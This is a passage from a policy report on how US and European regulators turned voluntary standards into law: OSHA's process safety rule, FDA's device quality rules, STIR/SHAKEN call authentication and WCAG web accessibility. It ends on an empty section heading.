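The transport department required the solution to be at least half water, but EPA's version said only "aqueous". EPA added the half-water condition in guidance in 1992 and in the regulation itself in 2020. The rule keeps the 24% figure and still does not require a test of sustained burning. Under EPA's guidance, a waste that is 77% water, 13% alcohol and 10% some other liquid qualifies for the exemption, even if the other liquid is the reason it flashes. A commenter asked EPA to close this gap, but the agency said that further changes needed more study. The 24% figure came from another government rule, not a voluntary standard, but it shows that a threshold can stay in law even without a good test method.

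Test methods can also be dropped before they become law. In the 1970s the Bureau of Mines devised a test for oxidisers, substances that make other materials burn more fiercely, by mixing them with red oak sawdust and timing how fast the mixture burned. It also proposed tests for flammable solids. Two independent contractors tried both sets of tests and could not get reproducible results, so EPA defined the categories in words instead. The rule still describes an ignitable solid as one that, when ignited, "burns so vigorously and persistently that it creates a hazard", and includes no test for deciding whether a solid meets that description.

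## Management duties and definitions: chemical plants and medical devices

OSHA's 1992 rule for chemical plants and FDA's 2026 quality rule for device makers deal mainly with how a firm organises its work. Both agencies took most of their rule's structure from private texts. Regulators in the United States and Europe have been much less willing to use private texts to set the level of acceptable risk.

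### From Bhopal to OSHA's 1992 rule

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate and killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then investigated American firms that made or used the chemical. It found that its own rules limited everyday exposure and covered equipment for flammable liquids, but none were designed to prevent a large accidental release. In August 1985 a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people, and OSHA began a trial programme of special inspections.

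The programme's final report recommended rules on how firms manage their plants and advised against detailed equipment rules, which tend to "freeze technology". OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the final rule with its official explanation, shows how much private guidance appeared in the same years. Chemical engineers set up a centre for process safety in 1985, and the trade association behind Responsible Care published a report on the subject. Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, issued recommendations in December 1988. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published Recommended Practice 750, a 22-page voluntary document on managing process hazards.

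In October 1989, an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 24 people by OSHA's count and injured 132. The explosion more likely sped up OSHA's work on a process safety rule than started it, because OSHA had been inspecting plants with such a rule in mind for several years and ORC's recommendations were already ten months old. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules*, however, attributed OSHA's effort to the accident.

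OSHA proposed its rule on 17 July 1990, twelve days after another explosion near Houston killed 17 people. That November, in the Clean Air Act Amendments, Congress ordered the agency to issue a process-safety standard within a year and listed 14 things the standard had to require. OSHA published the final rule in February 1992 as 29 CFR 1910.119.

The statute determined much of the rule's structure. OMB had suggested letting each firm use its own hazard analysis to decide which of the other duties it needed to carry out. OSHA replied that Congress had not allowed this.

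OSHA also decided that no consensus standard on the subject existed. It used ordinary rulemaking, which drew more than 175 comments and almost 4,000 pages of testimony. That process let OSHA rewrite private texts, which it could not do under the 1971 fast track.

### API's 11 elements and OSHA's 14

*Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared* (Ozog and Stickles, 1991) traces both API's practice and OSHA's proposal to the ORC report, so the close match between them doesn't prove that OSHA copied API. The table compares API's practice with the final rule.

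| API's practice, 1990 | OSHA's rule, 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety information | Same subject | Kept |
| Process hazards analysis | Same subject; update every five years | Kept |
| Operating procedures | Same subject; yearly check that they are current | Kept |
| Management of change | Same subject | Kept |
| Pre-startup safety review | Same subject | Kept |
| Incident investigation | Same subject | Kept |
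| Emergency response | Same subject | Kept |
| Training, with a refresher every three years | Same interval | Kept |
| Quality and integrity of critical equipment | Integrity of listed types of equipment | Changed |
| Safe work practices for several dangerous jobs | Permits for work that could ignite something; general safe work practices | Changed |
| Audits every three to five years | Audits at least every three years | Changed |
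| None | Duties concerning contractors | Added |
| None | Employee participation | Added |
| None | Trade secrets | Added |

OSHA first proposed refresher training every year, then adopted API's three-year interval. It also borrowed some of API's wording, including a provision that if the original technical information about an old process no longer exists, the firm may recreate it during the hazard analysis.

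Both texts centre on the hazard analysis. The firm first gathers data on the chemicals, the equipment and the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow. A team then looks for ways the process could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, one common method, the team takes each section of the plant and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed. It records the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards, and recommends changes. "Management of change" keeps the analysis valid by requiring the firm to review the effect on safety before it alters a process, except when it replaces a part with an equivalent one.

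OSHA's proposal allowed six methods of hazard analysis. Exxon and many others objected that a closed list would shut out better methods, and OSHA agreed to accept any suitable method that covered the required subjects. The rule on flammable waste, by contrast, accepts only the tests it lists. Two good methods of hazard analysis can produce the same list of problems.

Two of the added elements addressed disputes that API's document had not covered. One concerned contractors, on whom the industry relied heavily. A contractor had been working near the release at Phillips. OSHA commissioned a study of contract labour from the John Gray Institute. Reviewers at two Texas universities, working for a business group, attacked the study's methods, and OSHA did not rely on it. The agency still expanded the contractor duties, based on other evidence. A plant must now check a contractor's safety record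 before hiring it and keep a log of injuries to the contractor's workers.

The requirement for employee participation came from Congress. Some unions wanted a seat on the hazard-analysis team, while oil companies wanted to choose members for their expertise alone. OSHA required employers to consult workers and their representatives and to show them the results of the analysis. It also required one team member to be an employee who knew the process, but it did not reserve a place for a union.

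### The same five tons, measured differently

A plant has duties under the API standard or the OSHA rule only if it handles enough of a dangerous substance. API's *Management of Process Hazards* (1990) covered flammable substances if an accident could release more than 5 tons of gas or vapour within minutes, "based on credible failure scenarios". OSHA kept the 5-ton figure but applied it to the amount a process contains. Its rule covers a process with 10,000 pounds (5 US tons) of flammable liquid or gas, regardless of how much could escape as vapour.

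API objected that only a small part of a crude oil spill vaporises at once, so 10,000 pounds of crude is much less dangerous than the same weight of lighter hydrocarbons. It offered a compromise based on the amount that would vaporise under worst-case conditions. OSHA rejected this because firms and inspectors would have to judge what the worst case was, and because spilled liquid can burn without exploding. The resulting rule was simpler to enforce and covered more plants. It also dropped the word "credible", which had let firms leave out accidents they considered too unlikely.

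For toxic chemicals, API used a formula called the substance hazard index. It divides the concentration a chemical's vapour can reach in air at 20 °C by the concentration that causes death or permanent disability within an hour:

Index = (P ÷ 760 × 1,000,000) ÷ T

API's practice covered substances with a hazard index above 5,000 if a plant held more than a threshold quantity. The index is the concentration a substance's vapour can reach in air divided by its toxic concentration, both in ppm. For example, a liquid with a vapour pressure of 76 millimetres of mercury can reach 100,000 ppm. If 10 ppm would kill, its index is 10,000.

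OSHA instead used a fixed list of chemicals, drawing on lists from API, ORC, two states, the World Bank and others. It set the threshold quantities with models similar to Delaware's. For explosive chemicals, it calculated the amount that would produce a blast pressure of 2.3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres. For toxic ones, it modelled how a gas would spread during a one-hour release. The lowest threshold is 100 pounds.

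OSHA had proposed using the hazard index to cover new chemicals automatically. Commenters pointed out that the formula needed toxicity figures from a private association, which had published only a few, and they objected to letting a private body decide what the law covered. OSHA dropped the formula, so it can add a chemical only through rulemaking. According to *Update to OSHA's PSM Regulation*, the rule had only a few minor revisions in its first 30 years.

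OSHA's fixed list left gaps. The agency had selected the list's reactive chemicals from those with the two highest instability ratings in a National Fire Protection Association guide. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, reviewed 167 serious reactive accidents that had happened since 1980. Only about a tenth involved chemicals with those ratings, and more than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's accident-prevention rules covered.

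API's voluntary text left out flammable liquids stored at atmospheric pressure without refrigeration. OSHA wrote a very similar exemption into its rule because another OSHA regulation already covered such tanks. In 1997 a review commission judge held, in a case against Meer Corporation, that the exemption applied even to tanks connected to a covered process. Four years later a tank of spent acid containing flammable hydrocarbons exploded at a Delaware refinery and killed a worker. The Safety Board asked OSHA to bring connected tanks under the rule.

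### How private engineering standards stay in use

API's Recommended Practice 750 is now inactive, and OSHA's rule never made it binding. Appendix D to the rule, which J. J. Keller reproduces, lists it as a source of further information. Other private standards matter more, because employers must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" and must follow such practices when they inspect and test it.

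OSHA's proposal named several organisations whose codes it would accept, but the final rule names none. A refinery might follow American Society of Mechanical Engineers codes for pressure vessels and API codes for relief valves. It can adopt a new edition without waiting for OSHA to change a citation. If equipment was built to a code no longer in use, the firm must show that the equipment is still safe, for example by checking it against the latest edition or by an engineering analysis.

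This flexibility makes it harder to know exactly what the law requires. In a June 2015 memo, OSHA told its inspectors to check whether firms that did not follow a "should" in a published standard had documented that their alternative was at least as protective. Trade associations challenged the memo in court, and in May 2016 OSHA replaced it with a milder one. The argument was much the same as the one over scaffold guardrails in the 1970s, except that this time OSHA had not copied the disputed words into a regulation.

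The phrase also means a weakness in industry practice can become a weakness in the law. On 23 March 2005 a vapour cloud exploded at BP's refinery in Texas City, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to ISHN, a safety magazine. The dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit. OSHA's rule required the hazard analysis to consider where buildings stood, but gave no distances, and API's guidance at the time set no minimum distance for trailers. After the Safety Board criticised the guidance, API published a new practice on portable buildings in 2007, which gave refineries a better engineering practice to follow without an amendment to the federal rule.

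### Accidents since 1992

OSHA predicted that after five years its rule would reduce injuries from potentially catastrophic accidents by at least 80%. OMB doubted this, and the evidence was thin. The evidence included one company's report of a 97.5% reduction and a safety consultant's experience with firms that had committed to long-term programmes. A power-plant project had achieved only a 56% reduction, but OSHA argued that a more comprehensive programme with legal force could plausibly add 25 percentage points.

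Nobody can properly test the forecast, because no consistent national count of such accidents exists for the years before the rule. Refineries remained dangerous. By OSHA's count, 36 major chemical releases at refineries killed 52 workers and injured 250 between 1992 and 2007.

EPA's later figures are more encouraging. Plants covered by its own accident-prevention rule reported 1,517 accidents from 2004 to 2013, or about 152 a year, and 488 from 2016 to 2020, or about 98 a year. But the decline began long after OSHA's rule took effect, and better technology, changes in the number of plants or incomplete reporting could explain part of it.

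A firm can have the required procedures without the protection they should bring, as BP did at its Texas City refinery. BP had used its procedure for reviewing changes for the trailers, but people moved in before the firm had finished the follow-up work. Enforcement was also weak. The Safety Board found that from 1995 to 2005 OSHA carried out only nine of its most thorough planned process-safety inspections nationwide, none of them at a refinery.

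### EPA's related rule

The 1990 amendments also required EPA to protect people outside the plant. EPA issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996. For the more hazardous processes, the rule adopted OSHA's requirements, except those on emergency planning and trade secrets, "with minor changes to address statutory differences" (EPA, quoted in Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information*). By 1996, two federal rules therefore contained much of the structure that ORC had recommended in 1988.

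EPA added a requirement, which OSHA had refused to impose, that firms calculate how far a worst-case release could travel and estimate how many people live within that distance. But EPA did not say what distance or number of people would be unacceptable.

The rule has since changed with each administration. EPA tightened it in January 2017 and withdrew most of the changes in 2019. In March 2024 it required outside audits after certain accidents and studies of safer technologies at some refineries and chemical plants. Most of the new duties were due to apply from May 2027, but in March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider them. The elements taken from OSHA have stayed in place throughout.

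### ISO 13485 and FDA's quality rule

FDA has gone further with medical devices and made a whole management standard binding. Since 2 February 2026, its quality rule (21 CFR part 820) has required device makers to run a quality system that meets ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for their industry.

The standard requires managers to set quality objectives and review the results. During design, the firm must write down what the device has to do, check the design against those requirements (verification), and then check that the finished device meets users' needs (validation). It must also assess suppliers, control documents, investigate complaints and correct the causes of defects.

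Much of ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, was already in American law before FDA adopted it. When FDA rewrote its quality rule in 1996, it modelled the structure on ISO 9001, a general quality standard, and on a draft of ISO 13485. The two texts then developed separately, so a firm selling in several countries had to keep track of small differences. In February 2024 FDA replaced most of its own wording with a reference to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 and gave firms two years to prepare.

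The definitions in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act override those in ISO 13485, so the standard does not determine what American law covers. FDA also wrote several other definitions or took them from its own regulations.

| Term in ISO 13485 | Meaning under FDA's rule | Source of the new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | "Device" | Statute |
| Labelling | "Labeling" | Statute |
| Implantable medical device | "Implant" | FDA's device classification rules |
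| Manufacturer | FDA's list, which includes contract sterilisers and firms that relabel devices | The quality rule itself |
| Safety and performance | Safety and effectiveness | The quality rule itself |

These substitutions affect what firms must do. ISO's definition of labelling covers labels, instructions and other information about identifying and using the device. The American statute covers any written or graphic matter "accompanying" a product, and in *Kordel v. United States* (1948) the Supreme Court applied that word to leaflets shipped separately. The last row matters because a device can perform as designed without helping the patient, for example if a laser delivers the stated power but fails to treat the disease.

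FDA kept nearly all of ISO 13485's management requirements and added some of its own, including more detailed complaint records and checks on labels before use. It also tied general phrases in the standard to specific U.S. rules. For example, where the standard calls for reports to regulators, a firm must follow FDA's rule on reporting injuries and malfunctions.

An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a firm from FDA inspection. Inspectors can now see some records that the old rule shielded, including internal audits and management reviews. Some manufacturers worried that this would discourage candid audits, but FDA replied that regulators in other countries already saw such records.

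### "As low as reasonably practicable" in Europe

ISO 13485 requires firms to manage risk but doesn't set an acceptable level of it. Most device makers use another voluntary standard, ISO 14971, for the details. The manufacturer identifies each hazard, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own criteria. It then reduces the risks that don't meet those criteria, weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit, and watches for new information after the device goes on sale.

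ISO discussed reducing risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable" in an advisory annex to the 2007 edition. Under this approach, a firm may consider cost as well as technical difficulty. Suppose an extra sensor would add €200 to the price of an infusion pump and prevent one minor injury in ten million uses. The manufacturer could decide the sensor was not worth the expense.

EU device law required firms to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2012 the European standards bodies reissued ISO 14971 with its main text unchanged, but added annexes listing seven points where following the standard would not satisfy the EU's device directives. For example, manufacturers could not disregard risks they considered negligible, count a warning in the instructions as a reduction in risk, or take economic considerations into account when deciding whether to reduce a risk.

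The annexes limited the presumption of conformity but left the standard's requirements unchanged, so a firm could follow every clause of ISO 14971 and still need to do more to comply with EU law.

Manufacturers reasonably objected that "as far as possible", read literally, sets no limit, since an engineer can almost always add another safeguard. Some safeguards also make a device worse. Extra shielding, for example, might make a portable defibrillator too heavy to carry to a patient.

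The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. The definition still doesn't include cost. ISO's 2019 edition moved the detailed advice on acceptability to a separate report and mentions several policies a manufacturer could adopt, including the "reasonably practicable" approach and the EU's. The Commission cited the European version in the Official Journal in May 2022. The management process needed little change because it works with either test.

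### FDA's partial recognition of ISO 10993-1

In 2026 FDA rejected part of ISO 10993-1 for a different reason. The standard describes how to judge whether a device's materials could harm the body, for example by irritating skin or damaging genes. FDA added the 2025 edition to its database of recognised standards on 25 May, and FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026), a notice published in August, lists it as the replacement for the previous edition.

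FDA can recognise only part of a standard. Its *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) explains that the agency lists each part it does not recognise and gives its reasons. *The FDA's Recognition of ISO 10993-1:2025*, an article from the device-testing laboratory NAMSA, reports that the information sheet in FDA's database lists two exclusions.

The smaller exclusion is the phrase "consumer products or". ISO allows a firm to treat the risk from a skin-contact device as low if the device's materials have a history of safe use in consumer products or medical devices. Under FDA's guidance, a firm can make that argument only for listed materials, and some materials common in consumer products are not on the list.

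FDA also excluded all of clause 6.9, on estimating biological risk. NAMSA's *ISO 10993-1:2025 Updates* describes the clause as an attempt to follow ISO 14971's method of assessing how severe and how likely a harm is. But FDA found that the clause conflicted with three sections of ISO 14971:2019, and gave no further explanation. NAMSA advises firms that call a biological risk acceptable or negligible to support that conclusion with evidence that fits ISO 14971.

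FDA preferred one voluntary standard to another, whereas in Europe a statute overrode a private view of acceptable risk. A manufacturer may still use clause 6.9 in its own work, but cannot rely on it in a declaration of conformity.

FDA had already recognised only part of an earlier edition of this standard. It did not recognise the annex table that showed which biological effects to evaluate, and its guidance uses a modified version of that table. According to Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy, FDA will accept declarations based on the 2018 edition until 1 July 2029.

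### Why the structure is easier to adopt

Firms and regulators can agree on a management duty without agreeing on the result it should achieve. In 1990 the chemical manufacturers' association, oil companies and the steelworkers' union all supported a rule requiring hazard analysis, though they would have had much more trouble agreeing on how many deaths a year were tolerable.

OSHA proposed that firms carry out a "consequence analysis" of possible accidents. Mobil warned that this might require probability calculations, and pointed out that there were no nationally accepted risk criteria for industrial processes. OSHA settled for a qualitative evaluation, partly because it lacked the data to define a reasonable quantitative one.

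OSHA also dropped a proposed requirement that employers implement their teams' recommendations. After many objections, the final rule instead required employers to see that recommendations were "resolved", which allows an employer to reject one if it records why. The change was sensible in part, since a team may recommend a poor solution and should feel free to suggest ideas it has not fully researched. But it also left the first decision about acceptable risk to the employer. OSHA later told inspectors to accept a refusal only on limited grounds, such as an error in the analysis or an alternative that gives enough protection.

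Statutes can also keep parts of a voluntary standard from becoming law. Legislatures have often set their own test, such as "as far as possible" in Europe or "safety and effectiveness" in the United States, and a private committee cannot relax it. Statutes also constrain definitions that decide who or what the law covers. When OSHA adopted ORC's definition of a catastrophic release, it removed the reference to people outside the workplace because it had no power to protect them. Duties to keep records or investigate accidents seldom conflict with a statute in this way.

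Governments can set a numerical limit on accident risk. Since 2004, Dutch law has generally barred new homes where a nearby hazardous plant would expose residents to more than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. That number came from public policy, and applying it requires an agreed method of calculating the risk.

Management duties can be expensive and still leave a firm free to accept a risk that its workers, its neighbours or a regulator would not. The criticism that industry accepts these duties because they require little was fair for Responsible Care, whose members could choose their own targets, but it fits the process-safety rule less well. BP estimated that its Marcus Hook refinery would need more than 50,000 hours of work to put API's practice in place, though Ozog and Stickles, whose firm advised refineries, put the usual figure at about half that. OSHA expected its rule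 to cost industry $863.5 million a year at first, before counting any savings.

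## Internet protocols and web accessibility

Most internet protocols don't need to be enforced by law, since anyone who ignores them can't connect. Some standards lack this pressure because one party pays to follow them and others benefit. A telephone company that checks its customers' caller ID mainly protects people who use other companies, and its calls go through whether it checks or not. A shop can keep most of its customers even if blind people can't use its website. Do Not Track and the British code for connected devices had the same weakness. Governments have mostly intervened in standards of this kind.

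### How carriers sign a call

Internet calling made it cheap to display a false caller ID number, a practice known as spoofing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telephone companies. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) cites an estimate that fraud, nuisance and wasted time from illegal automated calls cost the US economy $13.5 billion in 2020.

The industry's main technical response is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. It works on calls set up with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which carries call requests over internet networks:

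1. The originating carrier decides how much it knows about the customer and the number, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
2. It creates a short token containing the calling number, the called number, the time, the level and a code that helps investigators trace the call.
3. It signs the token with a private key and attaches it to the call request, along with the address of its digital certificate.
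4. Any carriers in the middle pass the token along.
5. The receiving carrier fetches the certificate, confirms that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key inside it to check the signature. If someone has altered the token, the check fails.
6. The receiving carrier compares the numbers and time in the token with the call itself, so a scammer cannot reuse a token copied from another call.

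The receiving carrier can then use the result in software that blocks calls or labels them as spam. The signature shows only who vouched for the call and whether the token has changed. It does not hide the information in the token, although the FCC describes that information as encrypted.

A carrier must meet three conditions to give a call an A: it put the call onto the internet network, it knows who the customer is, and it has verified the customer's link to the phone number. It gives a B if it meets the first two conditions but hasn't verified the link to the number. A C usually means the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad. If a dentist gets both the line and the number from one carrier, the dentist's calls would get an A. If the number came from another company, the carrier would normally give them a B.

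Even a fraudulent call can qualify for an A, for example when the caller rents a number under a real business name.

### From industry specifications to the TRACED Act

The IETF wrote the STIR half of the system. *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson and Wendt, 2018) sets out how to attach a signature to a call request, replacing an earlier IETF method. It left carriers many choices, so the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an American standards body, and the SIP Forum, an industry association, developed SHAKEN, a common way to use the new method. Wendt and Barnes (2019) added the three levels to the IETF's token but referred readers to the ATIS document for the definitions of those levels.

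Signatures are useful only if carriers can trust the certificates behind them. In 2018 the industry set up a governance authority to decide who could obtain certificates. According to the authority's annual report (STI-GA, 2026), one reason for leaving this to industry was that industry could react quickly. But a working group of an FCC advisory committee had proposed the authority's structure, and in November 2018 the FCC's chairman pressed the large carriers to have the system running within about a year.

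Congress legislated without waiting to see how many complied. The House passed the TRACED Act by 417 votes to 3, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 151*, and it became law on 30 December 2019. The act, U.S. Congress' *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019), defines STIR/SHAKEN as standards "proposed by the information and communications technology industry". It gave the FCC 18 months to make carriers use them on their internet networks.

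When the FCC made the industry's call-signing standard mandatory, it kept the technical design and the private governance. Its rules require carriers to follow three ATIS documents, one on signing and verifying calls and two on certificates. An industry-run authority still decides who can sign calls. A carrier that loses its access may now appeal to the FCC, but none had done so by May 2026.

The government mostly added rules about who had to comply and when. The general deadline was 30 June 2021. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists the exceptions. Carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer originally had until June 2023, but the FCC made the deadline a year earlier for those without their own network equipment because it thought they were a likely source of illegal calls. Two hardship exemptions remained in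 December 2025, one for small carriers whose calls start on a satellite link and one for carriers that cannot get the credential they need for a certificate. About 1% of filings (105) claimed the second exemption, and many did not fully explain why.

Congress also barred carriers from adding a separate charge for the technology to the bills of consumers and small businesses. It told the FCC to review the system every three years and replace it if necessary. Under the Act, carriers could avoid the mandate by showing within a year that they had already adopted the standard voluntarily and would finish implementing it on time.

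The strongest addition was a public database, opened by the FCC in April 2021, in which carriers must describe what they do to stop illegal calls and state whether they sign their own calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings. Carriers may accept calls directly only from other carriers listed in the database, so a company that the FCC removes can no longer hand its calls to American networks. The law thus imposes the same penalty, loss of connection, that follows automatically from failing to comply with other protocols.

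Each carrier must follow the ATIS editions in force on a set date, which was 31 March 2020 for the first group and their own deadline for carriers added later. Two carriers handling the same call can therefore have duties under different editions. The standards are still changing, and a July 2026 draft by Wendt and Barnes, *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information*, would replace their 2019 text.

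### What happened to signatures and robocalls

More than five years after the main deadline, just over half of calls arrive with a signature. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of carriers that use its products. In the six months to early 2025, 42.8% of calls in its data were signed on arrival. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports 54.8%, the highest share TransNexus had recorded.

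Older telephone networks explain much of the gap. They do not use SIP, so they cannot carry the token. A call that crosses one loses its signature even if every other carrier on the route has followed the rules. TNS (2026), which provides call-analysis services, reported that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers had a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. It attributed the difference to the smaller carriers' slower move to internet networks.

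It is harder to determine how many calls lose their signatures along the way. The FCC wrote in 2025 that as many as 57.2% of calls that may start with a signature arrive without one. That number is 100% minus TransNexus's figure of 42.8% for calls that arrive signed, so it also includes calls that nobody signed.

Congress foresaw the problem and required the FCC to excuse carriers with older networks until a method of authentication suited to their equipment was "reasonably available". Meanwhile, those carriers had to run a programme to prevent illegal calls. The open-ended delay was fair to rural carriers that had no suitable method to buy, but it left the original incentive problem in place, since a carrier that keeps old equipment destroys the value of signatures that other companies paid for. In April 2025 the FCC proposed to find that some existing methods were good enough. Under the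 proposal, summarised in the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, carriers would have two years to adopt one or upgrade.

When a call does arrive signed, its level helps somewhat in predicting whether it is a robocall. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. But carriers gave far more calls an A than a B or a C, so by these figures about 40% of signed robocalls with a reported level had an A. Some of these would have been legal, such as automated appointment reminders.

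Evidence about illegal calls is less reassuring. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half had an A or B attestation. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A. Numeracle has a commercial interest in stricter checks, but the bankers' analysis also found A or B attestations on many illegal calls.

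The best-known case involved Lingo Telecom, which gave A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer had a right to use the numbers. The cryptography worked, but the ATIS standard leaves each carrier to decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and suggests that the carrier's reputation will depend on how careful it is. Concern for reputation does little to restrain a small carrier that earns its money from robocallers.

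In May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the three levels into its rules and specifying the evidence a carrier needs for an A. A carrier could rely on having assigned the number itself, for example, but not on a customer's blanket promise. The FCC also asked whether ATIS planned to change the levels, since a definition copied into a regulation would not change with the standard. ATIS had warned in 2025, in comments about older networks, that "standards are not a proxy for regulations" and that an agency should first analyse whether a standard is suitable as a mandate. The trouble with A-level calls supports this warning. A vague definition that works among companies that trust one another is harder for a regulator to apply to companies that profit from the vagueness.

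The FCC has also acted against particular companies. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, as reported by Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

Complaints to the FCC about robocalls have fallen. The agency received 906,622 informal complaints from 2020 to 2024, which the In Compliance Magazine article *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. However, the FCC introduced call blocking, tracing and the database in the same years, and people may have stopped bothering to complain, so the fall is weak evidence of what signatures alone achieved.

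### Web accessibility: levels and the contrast formula

W3C publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which explain how to make websites usable by people with disabilities. It published version 2.0 in 2008, 2.1 in 2018 and 2.2 in 2023. Each version consists of testable statements called success criteria, sorted into three levels. Level A includes basics such as a text description for each meaningful image. Level AA adds requirements such as readable contrast, and level AAA adds more demanding ones such as sign language for recorded video.

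A page conforms at level AA only if it meets every A and AA criterion. There are 38 of these in WCAG 2.0, 50 in 2.1 and 55 in 2.2. W3C advises against requiring AAA for whole sites because some content cannot meet it, and the main American and European rules stop at AA.

The contrast criterion combines a test method with a threshold. The tester calculates the relative luminance of each colour, a measure of brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. This means converting the red, green and blue values from the screen's scale to amounts of light (R, G and B), then weighting them by the eye's sensitivity:

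L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

If L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, the contrast ratio is:

(L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

The 0.05 in the contrast formula allows for stray light reflected from the screen. Black on white gives 1.05 ÷ 0.05, or 21:1, the highest possible ratio. Level AA requires at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text.

Grey text in #777777 on a white background fails. Its luminance is about 0.1845, which gives a contrast ratio of 1.05 ÷ 0.2345, or 4.48, and W3C does not allow rounding up to 4.5. The next darker grey, #767676, has a luminance of about 0.1812 and a ratio of 4.54, so it passes, although few readers could tell the two apart.

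W3C based its minimum contrast ratio of 4.5:1 on older voluntary standards for display screens, which recommended 3:1 for people with ordinary eyesight. It multiplied this by 1.5 because people with 20/40 vision, who must stand at 20 feet to read what others can read at 40, typically lose some contrast sensitivity. Some designers object that the contrast formula overstates how readable text is when both colours are dark, so a pair of colours can pass and still be hard to read.

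American and European rules have kept the minimum text contrast unchanged, whereas FDA altered the electronics industry's output limit for hearing aids. One likely reason is that regulators adopted all of level AA at once and had no need to reconsider each criterion separately. The contrast minimum also has few determined opponents, since using a darker grey on a new site costs almost nothing.

### Which edition each law uses

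The first U.S. federal web accessibility rules, issued in 2000 under section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, drew partly on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 1.0 but used the government's own wording. A 2017 revision replaced that wording with a citation of WCAG 2.0. It also applied the WCAG criteria to documents and software outside the web, except for four that make sense mainly for sets of web pages, such as offering more than one way to find a page.

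In 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 for state and local governments under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In April 2026, days before the first deadline, it postponed compliance by a year.

European law applies the WCAG criteria through EN 301 549, a harmonised standard that contains them. A public body whose website meets the standard is presumed to conform to the Web Accessibility Directive of 2016. In December 2018, six months after W3C published WCAG 2.1, the Commission cited an edition of the standard based on that version.

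| Law | Who must comply | WCAG edition, levels A and AA | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airline rule, 2013 | Airlines, for their main websites | 2.0 | December 2016 |
| US section 508 standards, 2017 | Federal agencies | 2.0 | 18 January 2018 |
| US disabilities act rule, 2024 | State and local governments | 2.1 | 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more; 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts |
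| EU Web Accessibility Directive, 2016 | Public bodies | 2.1, through EN 301 549 | September 2020 for websites; June 2021 for mobile apps |
| European Accessibility Act, 2019 | Many businesses, including online shops and banks | None named in the Act | 28 June 2025; up to June 2030 for some existing contracts |

The European Accessibility Act requires websites to be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) group their criteria under the same four principles, so the EU put the guidelines' headings into binding law and left the details to an optional standard, EN 301 549. The Commission requested a new version of that standard to support the Act, and drafts of it use WCAG 2.2.

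The Justice Department kept all the A and AA criteria in its 2024 rule but changed how they apply. W3C lets a site meet the guidelines through a separate accessible version of a page. The department allows this only where technical or legal limits prevent the owner from making the main page accessible, because separate versions tend to go out of date. The rule also adds exceptions for archived material, some older documents and most content posted by outsiders.

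The department also softened the all-or-nothing test. A government that misses a criterion still complies if it can show that the failure barely affects a disabled person's use of the site. Text in #777777 would probably qualify. The department thus kept W3C's exact threshold, which software can check, and added a judgement about harm for cases just below it.

No federal regulation requires American businesses in general to meet a particular version of WCAG, but courts have often applied the Americans with Disabilities Act to their websites. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a blind customer sue Domino's Pizza over its website and app, even though the government had issued no technical rules. Settlements commonly require WCAG at level AA.

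Compliance remains poor across the web. WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of a million popular websites in early 2025 and found text with too little contrast on 79% of them. The results show that a free, exact and widely known test achieves little when most site owners lose nothing by failing it. The sample covered many countries and mostly private sites, so it does not measure how well governments follow their own rules.

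### The networking standard that government could not impose

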